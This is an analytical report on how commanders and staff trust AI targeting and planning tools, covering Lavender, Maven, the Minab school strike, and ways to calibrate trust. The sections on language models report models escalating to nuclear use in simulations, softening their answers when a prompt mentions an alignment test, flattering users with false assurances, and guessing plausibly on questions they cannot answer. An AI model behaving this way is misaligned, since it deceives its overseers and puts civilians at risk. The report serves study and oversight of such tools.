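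The army replied that +972 had exaggerated the role of both Lavender and Gospel, according to Responsible Statecraft. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says its analysts must examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept under the rules of engagement. But they make this point in a footnote that relies on one newspaper investigation. Just Security still cites reports that operators treated Lavender's recommendations like human decisions.

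These accounts disagree much more about what the operators did than about what the commanders did. Even in +972's version, senior officers saw the sample and approved the list. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. An officer with perfectly calibrated trust would have known that one name in ten was a mistake, but could not have determined in 20 seconds whether a particular name was one of them.

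Under the threshold rule for firing, striking on a label that is right nine times in ten makes sense only if you think killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as missing a militant. Whoever approved the list made roughly that judgement, even if not explicitly. The calculation leaves out any relatives and neighbours killed in the same strike.

A system that rates people needs a cut-off, and commanders choose it. Suppose 95 per cent of the 10,000 people it rates highest are militants, as are 80 per cent of the next 10,000. A strict cut-off that includes only the first group produces a list with 500 mistakes. A looser one that includes both groups doubles the list but increases the mistakes fivefold, to 2,500, even though the software and the officer who reviews the names are the same.

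### Decisions near the front in Ukraine

Ukraine's main systems look for equipment and positions more than for named people. Delta is a shared map of what drones, satellites and soldiers have seen. Kropyva runs on tablets and helps artillery crews aim, and GisArta matches targets with guns that can reach them. Kahn and colleagues describe all three as tools that combine sensor data and offer algorithmic recommendations.

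A junior commander can often approve a strike, as in the Ukrainian drone units that Jared Martin describes. His essay is one analyst's account rather than official data. Nobody outside Ukraine's armed forces seems to know how often these quick decisions are wrong.

If Delta shows a gun in a tree line, the crews can send a drone to check. This gives them prompt feedback on the map's accuracy, which people need to calibrate their trust. A planner who picks a building from a database may never learn whether the entry was right. However, the crews' feedback is limited to what a drone's camera can show, and it may not show that a building is a clinic.

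Some Ukrainian drone makers are wary of letting software find targets by itself. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. A crew that relied on the software to search the video would miss most of the targets. These companies also consider the risk of hitting civilians too high.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

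American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counts more than 13,000 in 38 days. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written for The Washington Institute by US Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan, gives both figures and describes Maven as the effort's central system. Anthropic's Claude, Maven's language model at the time, helped to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026).

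Officials and researchers have made several claims about how much time the tools saved, including public claims by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, and Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command.

| Who made the claim | What became faster | Before | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Unspecified processes | Hours or days | Seconds |
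| Stanley | Synchronising targeting in the region | Weeks | Hours |
| Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports | Getting information to senior commanders for a decision | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Conley | Getting threat intelligence to a cockpit | 20 to 30 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds |

The claims seem to describe different steps, so they don't contradict each other. None gives the time from first sighting to strike, or the time an officer spent deciding whether to approve a strike. Stanley also told Congress that the number of users had quadrupled. If so, about three in four users were new to the system and had little experience of when it goes wrong.

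A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone doesn't show that the reviews were careless. Planners had probably approved many of the first day's targets before the war, and several officers can review targets at once. Ten officers who each reviewed 100 targets in a 16-hour day would have nearly ten minutes for each target. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people approved the strikes or how long their reviews took.

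Published accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The software has changed since then, so these figures don't measure its accuracy in Iran, but they are a good reason to ask for new ones.

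The clearest success that officials claim for AI in this war is in sharing intelligence with aircrews, not in choosing targets. Conley told the Senate in May that his command had used AI "bots" since the first day to convert top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a lower classification and send it to aircrews. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that a team of nine did this, and that people supervised the process instead of handling each message. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days.

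Conley did not present the data, and avoided losses are hard to count. Hostile fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10. But the claim is plausible, because a pilot can do little with a warning that is half an hour old. It also makes sense for pilots to heed such a tool even if it is often wrong. If losing an aircraft is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary detour, a warning is worth heeding even when it has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. The bots might also release information that should have stayed top secret, and Conley gave no error rate for that.

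### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in total. According to the Associated Press (2026), the US government had not directly accepted blame by July. Cooper has testified, however, that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to use.

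Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two unnamed people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, who said Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The New York Times reported that the agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

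Human review also seems to have failed, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats CNN's account that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed the warnings. According to Harici, also a second-hand account, a target needed a senior officer's approval to join a strike list.

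If these sources are right, the commanders' mistake was close to the opposite of automation bias. They went ahead despite the software's warning that the data was old, when heeding it might have saved the school.

AI's role in the Minab school strike is unresolved. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role "unclear", but also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

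All of these could be true. If the record listed the site as part of a naval base, a tool working as designed would recommend it as a target. The error would have come from the database, and the tool would have helped move it quickly to a strike list. Only the inquiry could determine whether an analyst compiling the list by hand would have noticed the playground, and even the inquiry might not be able to.

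A general from outside Central Command submitted the inquiry's findings in April. The command kept them, and they were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that month that the Pentagon intended to hold them back until after the November elections. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. President Trump said he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

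The secrecy also made it harder for other officers to adjust their trust in the data. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency nearly always reviews all the relevant intelligence in detail, but by early July nobody had ordered such a review for Minab. The US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. The inquiry may be a good way to establish blame, but in the meantime commanders were still striking Iran without the lessons of those interviews.

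Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command has also added more public information, which could show that a building is a school, for example, and tightened its reviews of planned targets. The changes are sensible, but Maven still can't correct the official databases. Commanders may also have ignored the old warnings because they were in a hurry, and they could ignore the new ones for the same reason.

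A bill in Congress would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Minab suggests this requirement has a gap, because the outdated record was itself a non-AI source, and checking Maven's recommendation against it would have confirmed the mistake. The second source also needs to be recent and independent of the data behind the recommendation.

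### The hearing of 16 September 2026

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: two from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, two from research institutes, and an ethicist from the University of Massachusetts Boston. One of them, Steven Feldstein, had already argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026) that the Iran war would test the limits of protecting civilians.

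Nobody from the Pentagon was on the list, so the official replies come from other occasions. Hegseth told senators earlier in the year that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions, according to CNN. Trump told *Time* much the same, according to Good Morning America. Days after the hearing, The Yeshiva World reported that Pentagon officials said Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

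The officials are probably right about who decides, but the witnesses were talking about whether that person can tell a good target from a bad one. A senior officer reportedly had to approve each target before it joined the list that included the school. Approval gives an officer control only if they have time to check the target, information to check it against, and the authority to refuse.

Outsiders have few ways to find out whether officers had these things in Iran. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Representative Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, who was confident that a human is involved in every strike. As the headline suggests, some lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon could not describe what the AI was doing.

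### An officer's trust and an organisation's choices

An officer relies on a tool too much when they believe it more often than its record warrants. Even if every officer knows how reliable the tool is, an organisation can still rely on it too much by accepting a higher error rate than the task justifies or by setting a pace that leaves no time to catch errors.

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is N × (1 − r) × (1 − c), where N is the number of targets, r is the share that are right, and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The reviewer has little control over this number. Senior commanders set N, and they influence r by choosing the cut-off and deciding how old the data may be. They also largely determine c, because it depends on how much time and information the reviewer gets.

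Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target catches 10 of the mistakes and misses 90. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each catches 60 and misses 40. One officer can do the quick review in under six hours. The slow one takes 167 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 21 officers, so the army can't match its results by training one officer better.

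One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine replacing the officer with someone whose trust is perfectly calibrated, under the same orders and with the same time. If fewer mistakes would get through, the original officer's trust was part of the problem. If +972's sources are right about Lavender, the replacement would have made little difference. At Minab, an analyst who distrusted the old record would also have needed the power to delay a strike on a target that senior commanders wanted. Experiments like the one at West Point measure only the effect of the officer's trust, because the researchers set the time limit and the error rate.

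The time allowed for review also affects how much officers trust the list. A lieutenant who gets 20 seconds for each name may reasonably conclude that the list is reliable, because otherwise the general would have allowed longer. Trust that looks like automation bias may then be a fair inference from the general's orders.

An organisation can accept some errors without relying on a tool too much. Commanders may be right to act on doubtful information if waiting would let an enemy fire a missile at a city. That defence is weak for Minab. The building couldn't move, and the site had looked different from the neighbouring base for about a decade, so the military could have checked it long before the war.

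The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have done so. In 2022 it launched a programme to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security staff, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one. At the average pace of the first 38 days in Iran, a team of ten working eight-hour days would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and one person 84 seconds.

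## Trusting plans and predictions that cannot be checked in advance

Investigators can establish that the building in Minab was a school, but nobody can establish in the same way that a plan was good, even after the war, because the best available plan can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck.

A commander who chooses a plan with a 60 per cent chance of success over one with a 40 per cent chance will still fail two times in five. When that happens, investigators will see only the failure, because nobody tried the other plan. To show with the usual statistical confidence that a tool's plans succeed 60 per cent of the time rather than 50, an army would need about 190 battles of similar difficulty, which is more than any division fights.

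*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, discusses Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 Vicksburg campaign. Grant left his supply lines behind, marched between two enemy forces and took the city. His subordinate William Sherman had not seen that the plan could work. The plan may have been brilliant or a gamble by a general under political pressure, and the victory doesn't show which.

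This is why trust based on test scores transfers poorly from classifiers to planning tools. Developers can test a classifier on thousands of pictures with known answers, and the score is useful as long as the pictures resemble the battlefield. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Every battle differs from the training data to some extent, and the enemy tries to increase the difference. In the Air Force trials, judges could call a plan viable without knowing whether it would have defeated an enemy.

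Some officers would still like a score for each model. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026) proposes rating language models as if they were junior lieutenants, on character, competence and control. The ratings come from general tests of qualities such as truthfulness, safety and robustness. They could help an army reject a model that often gets facts wrong, but the top-rated model could still recommend the wrong river crossing.

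In February 2026, the US Army War College began giving AI models a mock version of its oral examination, a test closer to an officer's job. All four models passed without the course materials, according to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, and the conversation revealed differences between them that general tests had missed. That makes it a better test, but excellent marks do not guarantee success in battle, even for officers.

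### Puzzles, mysteries and fit

Pfaff, a retired colonel, argues in the monograph and in a shorter commentary, *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), that armies need a different standard for trusting plans. Armies now trust a tool because its past output was accurate. He accepts this standard for classifiers, since people can check a classifier's labels and retrain it.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King distinguish puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle or matching a signal to a known radar, has a right answer that more data and computing power help to find. A mystery has no objectively correct answer that more data would reveal. The enemy commander's intentions are a mystery, and so is how to respond to them. A tool's record on puzzles is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its advice on mysteries.

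Having experienced officers judge the advice is one safeguard, but Pfaff argues, following the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, that it weakens as tools improve, because the people watching them lose attention and skill, as Patriot crews did. Admiral Vandier of NATO said in an interview quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) that using AI changes how people use their brains, and that they need to remain able to critique what they see. Officers also learn to handle mysteries partly by working through puzzles, so a lieutenant who has never pieced together a picture of the enemy by hand will have less experience to draw on when judging what the picture means.

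Pfaff concludes that an army should judge people, software, data and procedures together, by how well they fit the situation. He divides fit into three parts:

- Representational fit is how accurately and clearly the system shows the staff what matters, including what it is unsure of.
- Inferential fit is how well people and tools together produce explanations that are plausible, agree with the evidence and help the commander act.
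- Adaptive fit is how well they revise those explanations and decisions when events contradict them.

In his example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too far apart for a defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. The soldiers suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They have the software look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support one explanation or the other, and it updates its assessment as reports arrive. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning to the best available explanation.

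The staff would score each part of fit in every decision cycle and watch the trend. Falling scores would be a sign that their understanding of the battlefield was becoming less accurate. He points out that predators do not have to catch everything they chase, and the standard here is likewise to succeed often enough, not to be certain.

### Can anyone measure fit before a battle?

Pfaff's account of how tools change a staff is persuasive, but his measures, much like the plans, can't be fully checked in advance. He concedes that no one can fully assess a decision until someone has carried it out. He also says that fit need only be "good enough", meaning better than any competitor's, but a headquarters can't know before the fighting how good the enemy's fit is.

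Several of the measures are again measures of reliability. For spotting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real anomalies that the software catches. Calculating it requires knowing the right answers. For other measures, staff officers would score how plausible the system's explanations are and whether they think its output leads to effective action. These scores depend on the officers' opinions, so a staff with automation bias would give high marks to a bad tool.

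A vague standard could also let suppliers excuse poor products. If a plan fails, they can say that the software was fine but the staff adapted badly, or that the situation changed. Pfaff sees a similar danger in how armies assign blame. If they hold commanders responsible only for what they can know about an opaque system, commanders could use its opacity to excuse human failure. He recommends that the Army develop metrics of fit, so it cannot yet base software purchases on them. It would first need to show that two teams independently scoring the same headquarters reach similar results.

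Adaptive fit is the easiest part to assess, because an exercise can test some of it. The organisers can declare a bridge destroyed halfway through and time how long the staff and their software take to notice and change the plan.

### Scoring the predictions inside a plan

A rival answer is to break a plan into predictions that can soon be checked against events. A plan to cross a river tonight assumes that the bridge will hold, the fuel will arrive and the enemy will stay where it is. The staff will know by morning whether each assumption was true. This makes Pfaff's line between puzzles and mysteries less firm than it looks. He classes enemy intent as a mystery, but a question about it, such as whether a brigade will move before dawn, has a definite answer at dawn.

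The usual measure for such predictions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will bear the tanks | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
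| The fuel will arrive by six | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The enemy brigade will move tonight | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The river will rise by a metre | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.58, so the score is 0.58 ÷ 4 = 0.145. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If the true chance of an event is 70 per cent, a forecaster who states 70 per cent can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one who claims certainty can expect 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. A staff could easily record 20 such forecasts a day, so it would have a useful record within weeks. It could also score its own officers on the same questions to see whether the tool scores better.

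This kind of score works poorly for rare events. Suppose the enemy attacks on one night in 100. A tool that puts the chance at zero every night scores 0.010. Another tool gives 10 per cent on the quiet nights and 60 per cent on the night of the attack, and scores 0.0115, which is slightly worse. Any commander would prefer the second tool, because only it warned of the attack. Forecasts of rare disasters need a separate score that reflects the harm a miss would cause.

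Enemies also react. If a tool predicts that the enemy will move tonight and the brigade visibly mines the road, the enemy may stay put. The forecast then counts as wrong even though it helped the brigade stop the move. Worse, an enemy can deliberately repeat a pattern until the tool predicts it, then break it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, each model forecast the other's next move on a ladder that ran from complete surrender, at −95, to all-out nuclear war, at 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by only 85 points on average. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On the final turn, Gemini 3 Flash cited that reputation and predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear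 campaign, and the simulation's random accident rule then escalated it to all-out war. Averaging the forecast errors over all 19 turns would give that final error the same weight as any other.

Scores also leave out questions that nobody asked. In July 2025, Army officers in a War College exercise used a language model while writing a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the officers never considered Taiwan and the model never mentioned it. That omission would have mattered even if every forecast in their proposal had been right. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the way such models work prevents them from reasoning abductively, but one exercise with one model is far too little evidence to show that.

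Even so, forecast scores are a better place to start than fit. They are easy to calculate, two people will get the same number, and a supplier will find them hard to dispute. The staff still has to judge whether the plan addresses the right questions and what to do when the enemy stops behaving as before. Pfaff's emphasis on adaptation is useful here.

### Language models as staff advisers

Language models make this judgement harder because they will answer almost any question from a staff. Perry lists uses at nearly every stage of planning, from summarising the higher headquarters' guidance to proposing courses of action, playing the enemy and drafting the order. Some senior officers already consult them informally. According to Small Wars Journal, Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told a convention, "Chat and I are really close lately." He also mentioned using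 the technology to predict supply shortages.

A language model can present a bad plan as neatly as a good one, while a tired captain's bad plan often looks bad. Pfaff gives the example of Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that could not calculate movement rates or work with terrain, and would guess when asked about them.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a War College wargame on 18 July 2025 in which a team asked the AI tool Donovan, then running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer software may well account for resource limits. But resources were the part of the plan that the team could have checked in advance,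 and the players treated them as if they could not be checked.

Models also tend to agree with their users, which computer scientists call sycophancy. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines the risk for military planning. In an example from the Asser Institute's summary of the article, an AI assistant tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. Models learn this tendency in training, from people's affirming language and from evaluators who favour agreeable answers.

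The best evidence on how sycophancy affects decisions is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who first leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers became more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had expected people to move further apart.

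Their explanation is that users learn to discount the flattery and keep the information. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought people together less, but still didn't drive them apart. This is good reason to doubt that an agreeable model must make a staff more extreme. It is weaker evidence about the family in the building, because an average improvement across many decisions can hide an occasional false assurance that kills someone. Staff officers often know what their general wants to hear, so the model's agreement may add to pressure that the participants didn't face.

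### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied models' strategic advice by having the models play crisis simulations on their own. In an influential 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models each controlled imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear use, and that no pattern predicted it. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

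Those models are now obsolete, but later ones have escalated too. In Payne's 21 games, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of the games it played, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

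*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action, a task closer to staff work. The 76 escalation scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses. The rate for nuclear use and nuclear threats combined ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

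The models' inconsistency is a bigger problem for calibrating trust. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks only once has no sign that the next answer might differ. Consistency doesn't guarantee sound advice either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

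Small changes in the prompt can matter just as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, collecting 12,800 judgements.

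| Change to the prompt | Models | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country advised: United States to North Korea (Jensen and colleagues) | Average of eight | 10% nuclear threat or use | 31% |
| Language: English to Japanese, sides level (Touchent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% launch | 17% |
| Language: English to Japanese, already winning (Touchent) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% launch | 13% |
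| Added instruction to reason in English, already winning (Touchent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% launch | 93% |
| Added sentence about a test of alignment with human values (Chupilkin) | Average of 20 | Willingness of 20.7 | 7.3 |

Some of this variation may be sensible. Countries have different nuclear doctrines, and a good adviser would take them into account. Advice that depends on the language of the question is much harder to defend, particularly in an alliance whose officers may ask in different languages. The effect isn't universal, since five of Touchent's nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The launch rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave in a real crisis, because the prompt made launching certain to win and didn't mention civilians.

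Chupilkin's result also casts doubt on test scores. Without the added sentence, the chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than any other factor. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 of them, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. If a model can tell that it is taking a safety test, its score may not show how it will advise a headquarters.

None of these crisis simulations gave a model's advice to a person who then had to decide, so they can't show how often an officer would accept it. An officer would presumably question a recommendation to launch a nuclear strike, but the flawed plan at the War College was accepted because it looked ordinary.

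## Ways to bring trust into line with performance

The War College team could have found the flaw in its AI-written plan by adding up the resources the plan required. Most remedies for badly calibrated trust try to prompt such checks or make them quicker. Almost any obstacle between officers and a tool's advice will make them rely on it less, but it is much harder to get them to reject bad advice while still accepting good advice.

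*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested ways to reduce over-reliance on a language model's advice. Its 400 participants answered logic questions and made numerical estimates, then saw the advice and could change their answers. Some of the advice came with a warning that the model makes mistakes, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left out the final answer so that people had to work it out. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

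### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence display takes the officer only a second or two to read. In principle it reduces both undertrust and overtrust, since a high score encourages the officer to accept the advice and a low score encourages the officer to check it.

In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Those who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who didn't, and were more likely to change what they were doing when the advice wasn't working. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy got a weaker result in 2020, when people used an AI to predict strangers' incomes. Seeing the AI's confidence brought their trust closer to its accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. These participants probably knew little that the AI didn't, whereas a pilot can feel how the aircraft is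 handling. If that explains the difference, a confidence score helps most when the officer has another source of information.

Staff can also use a tool's confidence to decide which outputs to check. Suppose a tool labels 100 vehicles. It is confident about 80 labels, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and unsure about the other 20, of which 30 per cent are wrong. That makes 1.6 + 6 = 7.6 errors on average. An analyst who catches nine errors in ten would remove 5.4 by checking only the 20 unsure labels. Checking all 100 would remove 6.8 but take five times as long.

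The saving depends on scores that are accurate under present conditions, not just on the developers' test set.

### Showing reasons and expected outcomes

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed that a tool should give its user three levels of information. For the four trucks under the trees, they might look like this:

- Level 1, the proposed action: send the second drone to follow the trucks.
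- Level 2, the reasoning: this is the closest drone with enough fuel, and no guns are in range.
- Level 3, the expected outcome: a 70 per cent chance of keeping the trucks in view for an hour, less if the cloud comes down.

Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended two plans for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. The more levels of information participants saw, the better they performed, and they took no longer to decide. But the agent's mistakes came from overlooking intelligence or commander's guidance, which participants could compare with its reasons. The agent was also wrong often enough to give them good reason to stay alert.

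Other experiments have found that explanations make people more credulous. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

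Five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help, help reconcile these results. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than finding one's own, but did little when the maze was easy to solve unaided. Kim's participants likewise relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

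A tool's reasons are worth showing if they shorten the time needed to check its recommendation. "Closest aircraft with a suitable weapon" doesn't help an officer who is wondering about cloud, but "Infrared-guided, needs clear sky, no weather data received" takes about as long to read and shows that the tool hasn't accounted for the weather. Explanations like this are harder to write because the developer has to know which conditions would make the recommendation fail.

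### Answering before the tool does

Another approach is to have people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an army that chose its software by user satisfaction would tend to reject them. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

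This is likely to increase under-reliance, because people usually give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's, and an officer who has just announced that a track is friendly has some pride in being right.

Working out an answer before seeing the software's also takes time. In the second of the Air Force trials, people needed about 16 minutes to match weapons to targets by hand. If they had to do that first, the software would save them no time. A quicker method is for a staff officer to spend two minutes, before opening the tool's plans, writing down what would rule a plan out, such as a bridge too weak for the tanks. The officer could then check the plans against that list without having a plan of their own to defend.

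### Practising with a tool that fails

Letting people see a tool fail is more effective than telling them it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant with help from a diagnostic aid. Half of them saw the aid fail during training, and the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

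Feedback on a person's own judgement can help too, but people need different kinds. *Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overrated their own ability relied on an AI too little. A tutorial that revealed the AI's mistakes and helped people judge their own performance made these people rely on it more appropriately, but it could worsen the reliance of people who underrated themselves. A lecture to the whole headquarters on the dangers of AI would have the same drawback. War on the Rocks recommends teaching operators about their own tendency to overtrust machines, citing evidence from road safety that people correct bad habits once they notice them. It also suggests evaluating operators continuously, as air forces do with aircrew.

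Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, and screeners find out at once whether they missed one. A headquarters could plant errors in a tool's output in the same way, provided the software removed them before anyone acted on them. An officer who catches 18 of 30 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 60 per cent, give or take about 18 points. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about 10 points.

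Planting errors also keeps people watching for mistakes that would otherwise be rare, and each one takes perhaps a minute. But if a tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the trainers plant errors in another 10 per cent of its output, officers may conclude that it is bad and stop using it. They need to see its real error rate alongside their own score.

Armies could do most of this in exercises they already hold. Madison and colleagues describe the US Army's Warfighter exercises, in which a headquarters fights a free-thinking opponent in a simulation. The organisers could let that opponent feed false data to the headquarters' AI tools.

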